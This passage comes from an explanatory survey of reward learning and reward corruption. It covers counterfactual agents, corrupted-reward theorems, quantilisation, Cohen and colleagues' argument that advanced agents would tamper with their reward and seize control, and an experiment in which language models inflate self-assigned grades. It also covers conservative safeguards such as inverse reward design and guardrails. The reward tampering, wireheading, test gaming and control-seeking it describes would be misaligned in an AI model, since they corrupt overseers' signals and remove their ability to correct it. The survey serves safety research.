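Both agents learned by Q-learning, with random exploration 10% of the time, and the paper averages results over 1,000 runs for each setting. These are the values of the best policies:

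| What the agent believes about the parents | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's true value | Counterfactual agent's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" (riggable) | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" (riggable) | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Their answers are independent (unriggable but influenceable) | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, with each career equally likely (uninfluenceable) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

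If the parents are certain to disagree, both agents already know what the mother would say. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent's learning process gives the banker's reward function a probability of 1 only after the agent has asked her, so it takes four extra moves to ask a needless question and loses 0.4 under either reward function.

If both parents are certain to say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking. Without asking, it still gives the banker's reward function a probability of 1/2, so it values going straight to the money at 10/2 − 0.1 = 4.9. The correct reward function is the doctor's, so the true value is −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have been worth 0.9.

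If the parents' answers are independent, the standard agent asks its father because he is closer. Half the time he disagrees with the mother, and the agent pursues the wrong career for a true reward of −0.3. When they agree, it gets an average of 5.2, so its overall average is (5.2 − 0.3) / 2 = 2.45. The counterfactual agent walks to its mother, which takes two more moves but always gives it the right answer.

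The last comparison assumes that the mother is correct. If the father were correct, the standard agent's policy would be worth 5.2 and the counterfactual agent's only (5.0 − 0.5) / 2 = 2.25. The experiment therefore shows that the counterfactual agent follows its default policy's source of information, but not that this source is right. The results where both parents will say "doctor" are stronger evidence for the design, because the standard agent fails there whichever parent is correct.

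The task was also unusually easy for the counterfactual agent. The experimenters supplied the probabilities of the parents' answers and a simple rule for learning from them, and the agent had to consider only 36 combinations of location and belief. A real agent would have to predict what people would have told it if it had behaved differently.

#### Choosing the default policy

The counterfactual score requires a second simulation for every plan, in which the agent predicts the data the default policy would produce and trains the reward predictor on them. In principle the agent has to repeat this at every step, though approximations might take less computation. Everitt and colleagues point to early work on using neural networks to estimate counterfactual outcomes.

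Armstrong suggested a simpler method for systems that answer questions. Designers randomly decide whether anyone will read each answer, and train the system only on the unread ones. For example, a prediction of tomorrow's share prices might change those prices if people read it, but this can't improve the system's score, because only unread answers are scored.

For agents that act in the world, a safe default policy may produce little useful information. The agent can't ask a question and use the answer directly unless the default policy would have asked it too. This can be a serious problem with the database predictor, which returns the average of its stored rewards for any course of events it doesn't contain. If the default policy produces data only about its own actions, every other plan gets the same score. A better predictor could generalise from its data, but the data still need to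 describe situations the default policy doesn't enter.

Everitt and Hutter suggest a default policy that either seeks knowledge, or acts at random and concentrates its simulations on useful cases. Everitt and colleagues mention training the default policy in a closed simulation until it is reasonably competent, but no better than people at the task.

A counterfactual agent may also ignore a correction that people wouldn't have made under the default policy. Suppose a cleaning robot whose default is to stand still starts throwing away its owner's old letters, and the owner tells it to stop. If it had stood still, the owner would have had no reason to mention the letters, so the simulated data contain no such instruction. The robot will stop only if it treats the instruction as evidence of preferences that the owner would have revealed anyway.

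## Telling corrupted rewards from true ones

An agent with no incentive to influence its own evidence can still encounter a state where the observed reward is wrong. Suppose a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads 1. The robot could discount the reading if it had a model of how water affects the sensor. Without one, it can't distinguish the reading from the one it would get if its owner wanted it in the shower.

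The robot is an example from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, which Everitt and Hutter wrote with Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg. The paper treats broken sensors, wireheading, badly specified rewards and misread human behaviour as a single problem, because in each case the observed reward differs from the true one. It includes a real case in which Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and the agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for a high score while losing every race.

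### Opposite worlds with the same rewards

As in Everitt and Hutter's model, each state s has a true reward ř(s), here between 0 and 1, and a delusion function d_s, which the paper calls a corruption function. The agent now acts for many steps and starts out knowing neither the true rewards nor the delusion functions. The paper measures its performance by *regret*, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best agent that knew everything from the start. Its worst-case regret is the largest regret it could have across all the environments it might be in.

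If designers assume nothing about the corruption, every environment has a mirror image:

ř′(s) = 1 − ř(s) and d′_s(x) = d_s(1 − x).

The new delusion function undoes the change in the true reward and then applies the old delusion function, so the observed rewards are the same in both environments. For example, the robot might observe a reward of 1 both for standing in the shower and for baking cakes.

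| Activity | Observed reward | True reward in one world | True reward in its mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking cakes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot behaves the same way in both worlds because it sees the same data. Suppose that over t steps in the first world, the best policy earns a total true reward of M, the worst earns m, and the robot's policy earns G. In the second, mirror-image world, the best policy earns t − m and the robot's earns t − G. The robot's regret is then M − G in the first world and G − m in the second. These add up to M − m, so the larger is at least (M − m)/2. By applying this to the world where M − m is largest, the paper proves that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

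Results of this kind are known as *no-free-lunch* theorems. This one isn't surprising, since a model that allows every delusion function leaves no connection between observed and true rewards. But it means that designers have to assume something about the corruption. The shower and the boat race rule out one convenient assumption, that the observed reward is always close to the true one.

### Why better inference is not enough

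The paper assumes instead that some states are *safe*, such as those in a laboratory where designers have checked the sensors, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. It also assumes an easy environment, where the agent can reach and stay in any state and good states are common: at least half of the unsafe states have a true reward of 1/2 or more, at least a quarter have 3/4 or more, and so on.

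Two agents still do almost as badly as possible. One maximises the observed reward. The other maximises the expected true reward, given its beliefs about the true rewards and the delusion functions. It uses observed rewards only as evidence, so it would gain nothing by corrupting them.

Suppose the agent has visited all ten unsafe states, at most two of which are corrupt, and observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If it considers corruption unlikely, it will settle in the state where it observed 1. But the same observations are possible if that state's true reward is 0.1 and the true reward of the state where it observed 0.1 is 1. In that case, the agent gets 0.1 per step instead of 1, a regret of 0.9 per step. With n unsafe states, the paper proves that the worst-case regret of both agents approaches 1 − 1/n per step.

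Changing the agent's prior doesn't solve this, because for any state the agent might settle in, there is a possible world in which that state is the worst. The only exceptions are priors so even that the agent never prefers one state to all the others.

The consistency test doesn't solve this problem either. The agent expects to observe a reward of 1 in its chosen state and believes the state is worth 1, so the two distributions match. The paper concludes that using the reward as evidence is "no magic bullet".

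### Cross-checking rewards from other states

The agent in the ten-state example learns about a state's reward only while in that state, so it never finds evidence against a corrupt state that looks good. *Decoupled reward data* describe the reward of situations other than the one the agent is in when it receives them. For example, from the kitchen, the robot could ask its owner whether it should stand in the shower. If the shower affects the sensor only while the robot is under it, the robot will hear the answer correctly.

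The paper gives a two-state example, presented here as a kitchen and a shower. Each room has a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one room corrupts what the robot learns there. The pairs below give the kitchen's reward first and the shower's second, with a question mark for a reward the robot can't observe.

| Type of data | Learned in the kitchen | Learned in the shower | Possible true rewards |
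|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled data | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With ordinary rewards, the robot can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both places to be corrupt. With decoupled data, the robot can be certain that the answer is (0, 1), because every other possibility would make both reports wrong.

The agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from a safe state, or from more than 2q states. The second condition allows a majority vote. If q is 2 and the agent observes the reward from five states, at most two can be wrong, so at least three give the true reward. If every state meets one of these conditions and the agent can travel between all of them, some policy learns the whole true reward function in a finite expected number of steps. The agent that maximises expected true reward failed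 before, but with this better data its average regret falls to zero.

The learning could still take a long time. If D is the longest expected journey between two states by the quickest route, the paper's proof guarantees only that the expected number of steps is at most

4 · D · |A|^(2D) · |S|³,

where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. For ten states, four actions and a D of 5, this is about 21 billion. The proof relies on an agent that wanders at random, so one that explored deliberately should need far fewer.

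The paper compares several sources of data.

| Source | What the agent can learn about | Can it cross-check? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Its current state | No |
| A human's actions | States within a few steps | Sometimes |
| Stories | Any state that someone can describe | Probably |
| Careful human evaluations | Any state, even while the agent is in the lab | Probably |

The second row bears on the dispute between Armstrong and Christiano about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a certain state always sees the human choose the action that suggests they want to stay there. The human may want to stay, or may be trying to leave while the agent misperceives their action. Because of the probabilities of moving between states, the agent would see the same thing in either case. If it considers misperception less likely, it stays in that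 state forever, even if this is the worst choice.

The agent has no incentive to manipulate anyone, as Christiano argued, but it can still end up like an agent that has wireheaded. The paper adds that examples of this are much harder to construct than they are for a reward maximiser, so these agents may be less vulnerable to wireheading.

Cross-checking also depends on the corruption coming from the place where the agent receives the data. A wet sensor fits this assumption, but a mistaken owner doesn't, because the owner would give the same wrong answer in every room. The model also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and that its actions can't change how a state corrupts rewards. An agent that built a delusion box around itself and carried it everywhere would violate the second assumption, and the paper leaves that case open.

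### Choosing at random among good-enough states

When designers can't supply decoupled data and the agent has only the reward signal, the paper uses *quantilisation*, an idea from Jessica Taylor. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, and stays there.

With a threshold of 0.55 in the ten-state example, the agent chooses at random among the five states with observed rewards from 0.6 to 1. If the state with an observed reward of 1 is really worth 0.1, the average true reward is (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.62, compared with 0.1 for the agents that always choose that state. If no state is corrupt, choosing at random lowers the average reward from 1 to 0.8.

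To find a general limit on the regret, suppose k states reach the threshold. At most q of them are corrupt, so the agent picks an honest one with probability at least 1 − q/k and then gets at least δ per step. Its average regret is therefore at most

1 − δ · (1 − q/k).

If good states are as common as the paper assumes, the best threshold is 1 − √(q/n), where n is the total number of states, and the limit becomes 1 − (1 − √(q/n))². When 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the limit is about 0.06. When two of ten are corrupt, it is 0.69, still better than 0.9.

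Randomisation helps because, in all these examples, the corrupt states are the ones a maximiser prefers. If corruption were random, choosing at random would not help. It also matters whether the agent randomises over actions or over states. Suppose one action leads to a good state and a hundred lead to a corrupt one. An agent that sometimes picks a random action will nearly always reach the corrupt state, but a quantiliser picks at random between the two states, so it has an even chance of reaching the good one.

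The paper tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had 0.1. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps. These are the average true rewards:

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning, which favours better-looking actions but keeps trying others | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
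| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantiliser did much better with two or four goal tiles, though its results varied widely between runs because a bad draw left it on the corrupt tile.

The 0.05 and 0.13 in the first column, for one goal tile, are puzzling, and the paper doesn't explain them. All three thresholds exclude the empty tiles, so the agent should choose between the goal and the corrupt tile with equal probability and average about 0.45. The same reasoning gives 0.60 for two goals and 0.72 for four, which is close to what the paper reports.

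Most agents can't earn much by staying in one place, so the paper also describes a quantiliser that chooses among policies. It has to choose policies that get their rewards from different states, because otherwise they might all exploit the same corrupt state. The paper calls this version unsuitable for practical use. In the boat race, though, circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantiliser could have considered a large range of winning policies by giving up about a fifth of its observed reward.

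### An agent that considers the signal to be its goal

Cross-checking helps an agent find a state's true reward, assuming that true reward is what the agent should care about. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) question whether an advanced agent would assume this. If people send the agent a large reward because something in the world pleases them, it may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them. Cohen et al. argue that no observation can refute this conclusion.

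Michael Cohen explained the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to the agent as a reward. Two models explain everything the agent has observed so far:

- In the *distal* model, the reward is the number on the box.
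- In the *proximal* model, the reward is the number the camera sees.

Under normal conditions, both models assign the same probability to the rewards the agent receives, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The agent can tell them apart only by making the number the camera sees differ from the number on the box, for example by holding a card that says 1 in front of the camera while the box shows 0.5. It will then receive a reward of 1, which refutes the distal model. From then on, its best plan is to secure control of what the camera sees.

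The proximal model corresponds to Everitt and Hutter's u^RL, the utility function that equals the reward reading. Cohen and his co-authors add that the agent has a reason to tamper deliberately, to find out which function is right.

The experiment can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks the proximal model is unlikely. Suppose the agent gives that model a probability of 0.01 and expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work. The experiment takes one step and loses at most 0.5 in reward. If the proximal model is right, the agent can then raise its reward by 0.5 on every later step. The expected gain exceeds the largest possible loss once there are more than 100 later steps, because 0.01 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.5. If the probability were one in a billion, the agent would need more than a billion later steps.

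The consistency test might not prevent this. Let w be the agent's probability for u^RL. If its forecasting part already predicts with certainty that the card will produce a reward of 1, B gives that reward a probability of 1 and C gives it w, so the test rules out the experiment. But an agent that doesn't know where its reward comes from will forecast a reward of 1 with probability w. B and C then agree, so the test allows the experiment. The agent values it at w + 0.5 × (1 − w), more than the 0.5 it expects from honest work. Everitt and Hutter's stronger theorem avoids this case only by excluding utility functions that depend on the sensors.

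#### The assumptions and the replies

The argument as Cohen presents it in the interview has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it recognises when information is worth having.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias toward the distal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
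5. Its range of actions is wide enough that some plan would give it lasting control.
6. It can beat less capable opponents at a game that it is possible to win.

The first four lead the agent to tamper. The last two make the tampering catastrophic, because people would try to stop it and the agent would seek ever more resources to prevent them. Cohen and his co-authors wrote in a popular account for The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

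Cohen accepts that some agents would have the necessary bias toward the distal model. For a program that only plays chess, "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that evaluates its games. But an agent that works in the real world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

An interviewer suggested showing the agent some cards during training and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could switch to the theory that its reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the "doesn't count" button. This theory is a little more complicated than the original, and he thought it worth studying whether designers could create a large enough bias by adding many such complications.

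An agent that cares only about its next few rewards wouldn't find the test worthwhile, because it would have little time to benefit from the result. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the assumption about rational planning, which he thinks could make it safe. He is less optimistic about asking other advanced agents to stand guard, because they would also like to control their own rewards and might accept a deal that let them.

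A more basic objection is that a trained agent may not want reward. The interviewers attribute this view to Alex Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target*. Rewards determine which behaviours become stronger during training, but the resulting agent may never have thought about reward. One interviewer compared this to breeding the best dog from each litter without ever giving a dog a treat. The dogs may become very good at the task, but none would learn to want treats.

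Cohen answered with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it must work out what each game requires as it plays, so it has to treat the score as evidence about its goal, and it could interfere with that evidence. He also found it hard to believe that an agent could maximise reward far better than any person without trying to.

His answer is convincing for an agent that must learn its goal from feedback during the task. But the score on the screen and the reward used in training can be different signals. An agent might learn to read the score without ever observing the training reward, and it would then have no evidence that its goal was to raise that reward.

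The argument also has little bearing on less capable agents. When an interviewer asked about them, Cohen doubted that the argument would apply to an agent that couldn't take control, because people would shut the agent down as soon as it did anything that looked bad. This prediction is about agents that plan well, but an agent can also learn to corrupt its reward without planning to.

### What trained systems do

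Under Everitt and Hutter's deliberate-delusion assumption, an agent deludes itself only on purpose. But a trained system can start exploiting its reward without intending to, because training strengthens any behaviour that happens to earn a high reward. The boat-racing agent, for example, only had to come across the targets in the lagoon to start doing so.

#### Gaming a test and altering its result

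*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) makes much the same distinction as Everitt and colleagues did between reward gaming and reward tampering. The boat-racing agent gamed its reward function rather than tampering with it, because it hit the targets and the game counted them correctly. Africa and Ting use *wireheading* only for interference with how the reward is computed or observed, and treat it as a special case of reward hacking.

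Designers can fix a flawed test by writing a better one, but a better test won't help if the agent can alter the result. In that case, they need to keep the reward signal out of the agent's control.

Some cases are hard to classify. Africa and Ting mention a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so it appeared to be holding the object. They count this as reward hacking. But the gripper also gave its evaluators a misleading view, similar to how the robot with the diamond pictures falsified the input to its reward function.

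#### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested whether language models would inflate their own grades if those grades became their rewards. They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference summary.

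They compared three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What determines its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score |
| Honest | Yes | External score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | Its own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same instructions, so they differed only in whether the grade determined the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. After each round, the training method, REINFORCE, compared the reward with a running average and, if the reward was higher, made the model more likely to repeat that output.

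Africa and Ting's theory predicts that the models will learn to give themselves the maximum reward. If an action that controls the reward signal always yields 1, while honest work yields at most c < 1, each step of honest work loses at least 1 − c in reward, whatever the discount factor.

On summaries, Llama's results matched the prediction. In the Selfgrade condition, its reward rose to about 0.95, while its external score stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, its external score was about 0.20.

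Africa and Ting also measured *grade inflation*, the average grade minus the average external score. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest one. The models graded their summaries well above the external score even when a higher grade gained them nothing, and making the grade the reward added about 0.37. Some of that increase may come from worse summaries rather than higher grades, since Llama's external score was lower in the Selfgrade condition than in the control.

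The 0.55 is also hard to interpret as overconfidence. A good one-sentence summary can get a low ROUGE score because it uses different words from the reference, so a model might reasonably give itself a much higher grade. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation in the Honest condition was close to zero or negative.

Inflation in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20 on film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that models are more likely to inflate their grades when a task is ambiguous. But the smaller figure might simply reflect an easier task rather than more honest grading. A model that always gives itself a 1 has an inflation of 1 minus its accuracy, so if it classifies 80% of reviews correctly, its inflation can't exceed 0.20.

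Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this to suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. But the grade was the whole reward in this condition, so a correct answer earned nothing. The reward didn't favour wrong answers either, so Mistral may just have kept an ability it already had.

With an external reward, the models hardly inflated their grades on the two tasks with clear answers, which is some evidence that removing the incentive removes the tampering. The experiment doesn't support the idea that tampering has to be deliberate, because REINFORCE can produce grade inflation without the model ever forecasting a reward or comparing plans. Designers could apply the consistency test to such a model only if they could extract the two distributions that the test compares.

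The models also didn't have to find a way to tamper, since Africa and Ting gave them direct control of their rewards. The results therefore don't show whether a model would break into a protected scoring system. Africa and Ting warn that larger models might resist inflating their grades, or might do it more subtly. A model that understood its situation might also exaggerate its grades when they had no effect on its reward, to influence whether people trusted or deployed it.

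## Acting cautiously while the reward is uncertain

An agent can have accurate data and no incentive to tamper, and still be wrong about what people want. In the small chess example, suppose the agent gives u₁, the true utility function, a probability of 0.4. Losing honestly is worth 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, and the neutral board is worth 0, so an agent that maximises expected utility loses on purpose. A *worst-case rule* instead scores each plan by the candidate utility function that gives it the lowest value. Losing scores −1 under this rule, so the agent heads for the neutral board until it has ruled out u₁.

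This protection prevents the agent from learning which candidate is right, because both predict the same reward on the neutral board. If u₂ were true, the agent would forgo a utility of 1 in every game. Designers can reduce this loss by dropping improbable candidates from the comparison, or by letting a person try the risky options first.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward function

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies a worst-case rule to reward functions that people write by hand. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on maps of dirt and grass. The robot then meets lava, which her reward function doesn't mention, and drives through it.

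Their robot treats the function Alice wrote as evidence about the one she had in mind. It assumes she probably chose a function that produced good behaviour on her test maps. Let w be a possible list of true weights, one for each feature of the terrain, and w̃ the weights Alice wrote. Let φ̃ be the average amount of each feature the robot encounters on the test maps when it follows w̃. The robot's belief in w is then

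P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̃) / Z(w),

where β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the exponential term for every function she could have written. No route on the test maps touches lava, so the weight on lava is always multiplied by zero, both in the exponential and in Z(w). It has no effect on the result, and the robot's belief about lava remains whatever it was before Alice wrote anything.

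Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. As *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) points out, maximising expected reward over a set of reward functions is the same as planning with their average. If the robot thinks lava is as likely to be good as bad, the average weight is 0 and it will cross lava whenever that is the shortest route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a sample of weights from the robot's beliefs and choose the route ξ that maximises

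Σ_{s in ξ} min_w w · φ(s),

where φ(s) lists the features of state s. The robot scores each square by the sampled weights that make it look worst. A single sample that strongly penalises lava is enough to keep the robot away from it.

The experiments used simulated maps. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps were 5% lava. In the harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers for each square, whose distribution depended on the terrain. It still entered lava less often than a robot that took Alice's reward function literally. Both robots did worse when Alice defined her rewards using a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The cautious robot's inference became harder because it had to find weights on the original numbers that explained behaviour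 planned from the classifier's labels, and also work out how uncertain those weights were.

The same method reduced a simple kind of reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during training, but on the test maps some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The cautious robot went to a target that registered as the target on both sensors.

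#### Worst-case rules need a reference point

Adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change its ranking of plans, but it can change which plan a worst-case rule selects. Suppose someone adds 2 to both values of u₁ in the chess example.

| | Neutral board | Lost board |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ + 2 | 2 | 1 |
| u₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Worst case | 0 | 1 |

The agent now loses on purpose, even though u₁ still gives the neutral board one point more than the lost one. An agent that learns from numerical rewards can determine the constant, but one that learns from behaviour can't, because people with either version of u₁ would act the same way.

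Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure every reward function relative to a baseline. One option is to give the starting state a value of 0 under every function, so that a very uncertain robot stays where it is. If the chess agent starts on the neutral board, this restores the original table. Another option is to give the typical behaviour from training a value of 0. This option worked best in their tests, which they attribute to the similarity between their training and test maps. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

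The method has no proof of safety, and it makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. For example, a robot that had never seen a giant pot of gold would keep away from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer about such cases.

They also don't expect the method to work well unless one of the robot's candidates reasonably approximates the true reward function. Every candidate is a weighted sum of features. If the robot saw terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, any weighted sum that penalised lava might also penalise something harmless. Planning for the worst case among the candidates doesn't protect against a danger that none of them penalises.

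### Letting a mentor go first

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that is pessimistic about the whole world, including the source of its rewards. The agent starts with a list of *world models* that each predict observations and rewards from the history so far. It selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward under any selected model, then chooses the policy for which this value is highest.

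For example, if three models have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a threshold of β = 0.8 keeps the first two, and β = 0.95 keeps all three. A higher β therefore makes the agent more cautious.

Such an agent would hardly ever explore, so a *mentor*, either a person or a policy already known to be safe, sometimes acts for it. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses the action if the result beats the agent's own pessimistic estimate by more than a random margin, or if the agent's pessimistic estimate is 0 for every policy.

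#### The precedent theorem

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause an event that has never happened before. For any such event E, the true world model μ has a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens, after which every reward is 0 forever. Until then, no observation can distinguish the twin from μ, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its initial value. If the pessimism parameter β is high enough, the agent keeps the twin among the models it considers and gives any plan that immediately causes E a pessimistic value of 0. It will then choose another plan or defer to the mentor.

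The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

Suppose w(μ) is 0.1 and c_E is 0.01. To keep the risk below 1%, designers would need 1 − β to be at most 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, so β would have to be at least 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent learns to give the truth a higher probability before it takes over.

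Designers don't have to describe E or even recognise it when it happens. But the theorem can't protect against every new event at once, since every moment is new in some detail. If an event would take a complicated program to detect and the agent gives the event's twin very little probability, the guarantee is weak, and this weakness is also what allows the agent to act at all.

The theorem covers only the first occurrence. If the mentor causes a catastrophe once and the rewards continue, the agent will discard the twin that predicted they would stop. Designers must therefore trust the mentor not to cause the events they fear. In the chess example, though, this arrangement lets the agent learn what reward follows a loss, because the mentor can lose a game while the agent observes.

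#### What the agent gives up

In the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to 0. It can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 1/2, the agent eventually takes the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

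These results don't show how long the agent takes to catch up. They assume that the true world model and the mentor's true policy are on the agent's lists, and that the rewards it actually receives stay above some positive minimum. A list of all computable world models would make the assumption about the world almost harmless, but nobody could run an agent that used it. The theorem doesn't apply if a shorter list omits the true model. Cohen and Hutter hope that workable approximations will keep some of the benefits.

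### Acting on conflicting evidence

A learner's sources of information about the reward may disagree. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may say this to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but lack the willpower.

Multiplying the two pieces of evidence, as in Bayes' rule for independent sources, works badly if one of the learning methods is wrong about people. Suppose a method that interprets Alice's words favours toast by 0.99 to 0.01, while one that interprets her behaviour favours cake by 0.999 to 0.001. If the agent initially considered both equally likely, it ends up about 91% sure of cake because the second method is more confident, even if that method is wrong.

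Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the agent to become less certain in such cases. Their method, *Multitask Inverse Reward Design* (MIRD), starts with two reward functions, one from each source. It generates a mixture of example behaviours, some suited to each function, in a randomly chosen proportion. It then looks for a single reward function that would explain the whole mixture. Repeating this with different proportions gives a range of reward functions between the two sources.

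Each function in this range leads to average behaviour that is a mixture of what the two original functions would produce. If rewards are weighted sums of features, the true reward of the mixture is

α · R₁ + (1 − α) · R₂,

where R₁ and R₂ are the true rewards from following each source and α is between 0 and 1. The result can't be lower than the smaller of R₁ and R₂. If following Alice's words would be worth 8 and following her habits 2, for instance, the agent gets at least 2 from any function in the range. This holds even if the range doesn't include the true reward function, as long as the true function is also a weighted sum of the same features. But if both sources are badly wrong, the bound guarantees only a bad result.

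#### Keeping options open

The agent can also avoid actions that would make it impossible to satisfy some of the candidates later. Let Q_r(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect under reward function r if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. The harm an action does to the agent's options is

Impact(s, a) = E_r[max(Q_r(s, do nothing) − Q_r(s, a), 0)].

The agent chooses the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) − λ · Impact(s, a), where λ sets the importance of keeping options open. The penalty applies only when the agent chooses an action, so the agent may start a plan and then pause before an irreversible step.

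Suppose a cooking robot has one piece of dough, which can become cake or toast. One is worth 1 and the other 0, and the robot considers both possibilities equally likely. Baking a cake has an expected value of 0.5. It also rules out toast, which has a 0.5 chance of being worth 1, so its impact is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. With λ = 1, baking scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, while waiting scores almost 0.5 because the robot can still bake later. The robot therefore waits, which gives it time to ask.

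Whether a robot should act before it is sure of the reward depends on how much its designers trust their sources of reward information. In one test by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, a robot had only enough flour to make one food. One source gave cake a reward of 3, the other gave toast a reward of 3, and both gave pasta a reward of 1. The robot could turn the flour into dough, which could become cake or toast but not pasta. MIRD, a method for combining the two sources, considers only mixtures of making cake and making toast, so under MIRD the robot should make dough. A variant called MIRD-IF also allows for the possibility that each source is wrong about a different food. Pasta might then be the only food anyone wants, so the robot should keep the flour.

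MIRD-IF protects better against errors than MIRD, but learns less from what the sources have in common. If both sources recommend the same harmful behaviour, MIRD will confidently recommend it too. In the tests, both versions sometimes did nothing when making dough would have been a good choice according to either source.

### Limiting the probability of harm

The rules so far are for choosing a policy. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a *guardrail*, a separate check that rejects an action if its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. This probability is hard to estimate because it depends on which theory of the world is true.

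They compare the problem to a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is correct. If the members vote, the correct one may be outvoted. Following whichever member predicts the most harm would be safe, but one absurdly pessimistic member could then block every action. The guardrail should therefore consult only members whose theories are reasonably plausible.

Their rule orders the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. Suppose there are three theories:

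| Theory | Probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 |

With α = 0.1, the guardrail keeps theories A and B and estimates the chance of harm at 0.10. Lowering α to 0.04 adds C and raises the estimate to 0.90. Averaging over the theories would give about 0.08.

If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true chance of harm for any action. For example, if the true theory had a prior of 0.2, a 95% guarantee would require α to be below 0.01. When the data are *independent and identically distributed*, meaning that each observation comes from the same distribution regardless of earlier ones, a simpler rule eventually works. The guardrail uses the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. This is theory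 C in the table.

The guarantee applies to the estimate, so designers still have to choose a sensible threshold. An agent that took 25 actions, each with an independent 0.1 chance of disaster, would have a 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93 chance of causing at least one disaster.

#### The exploding bandit

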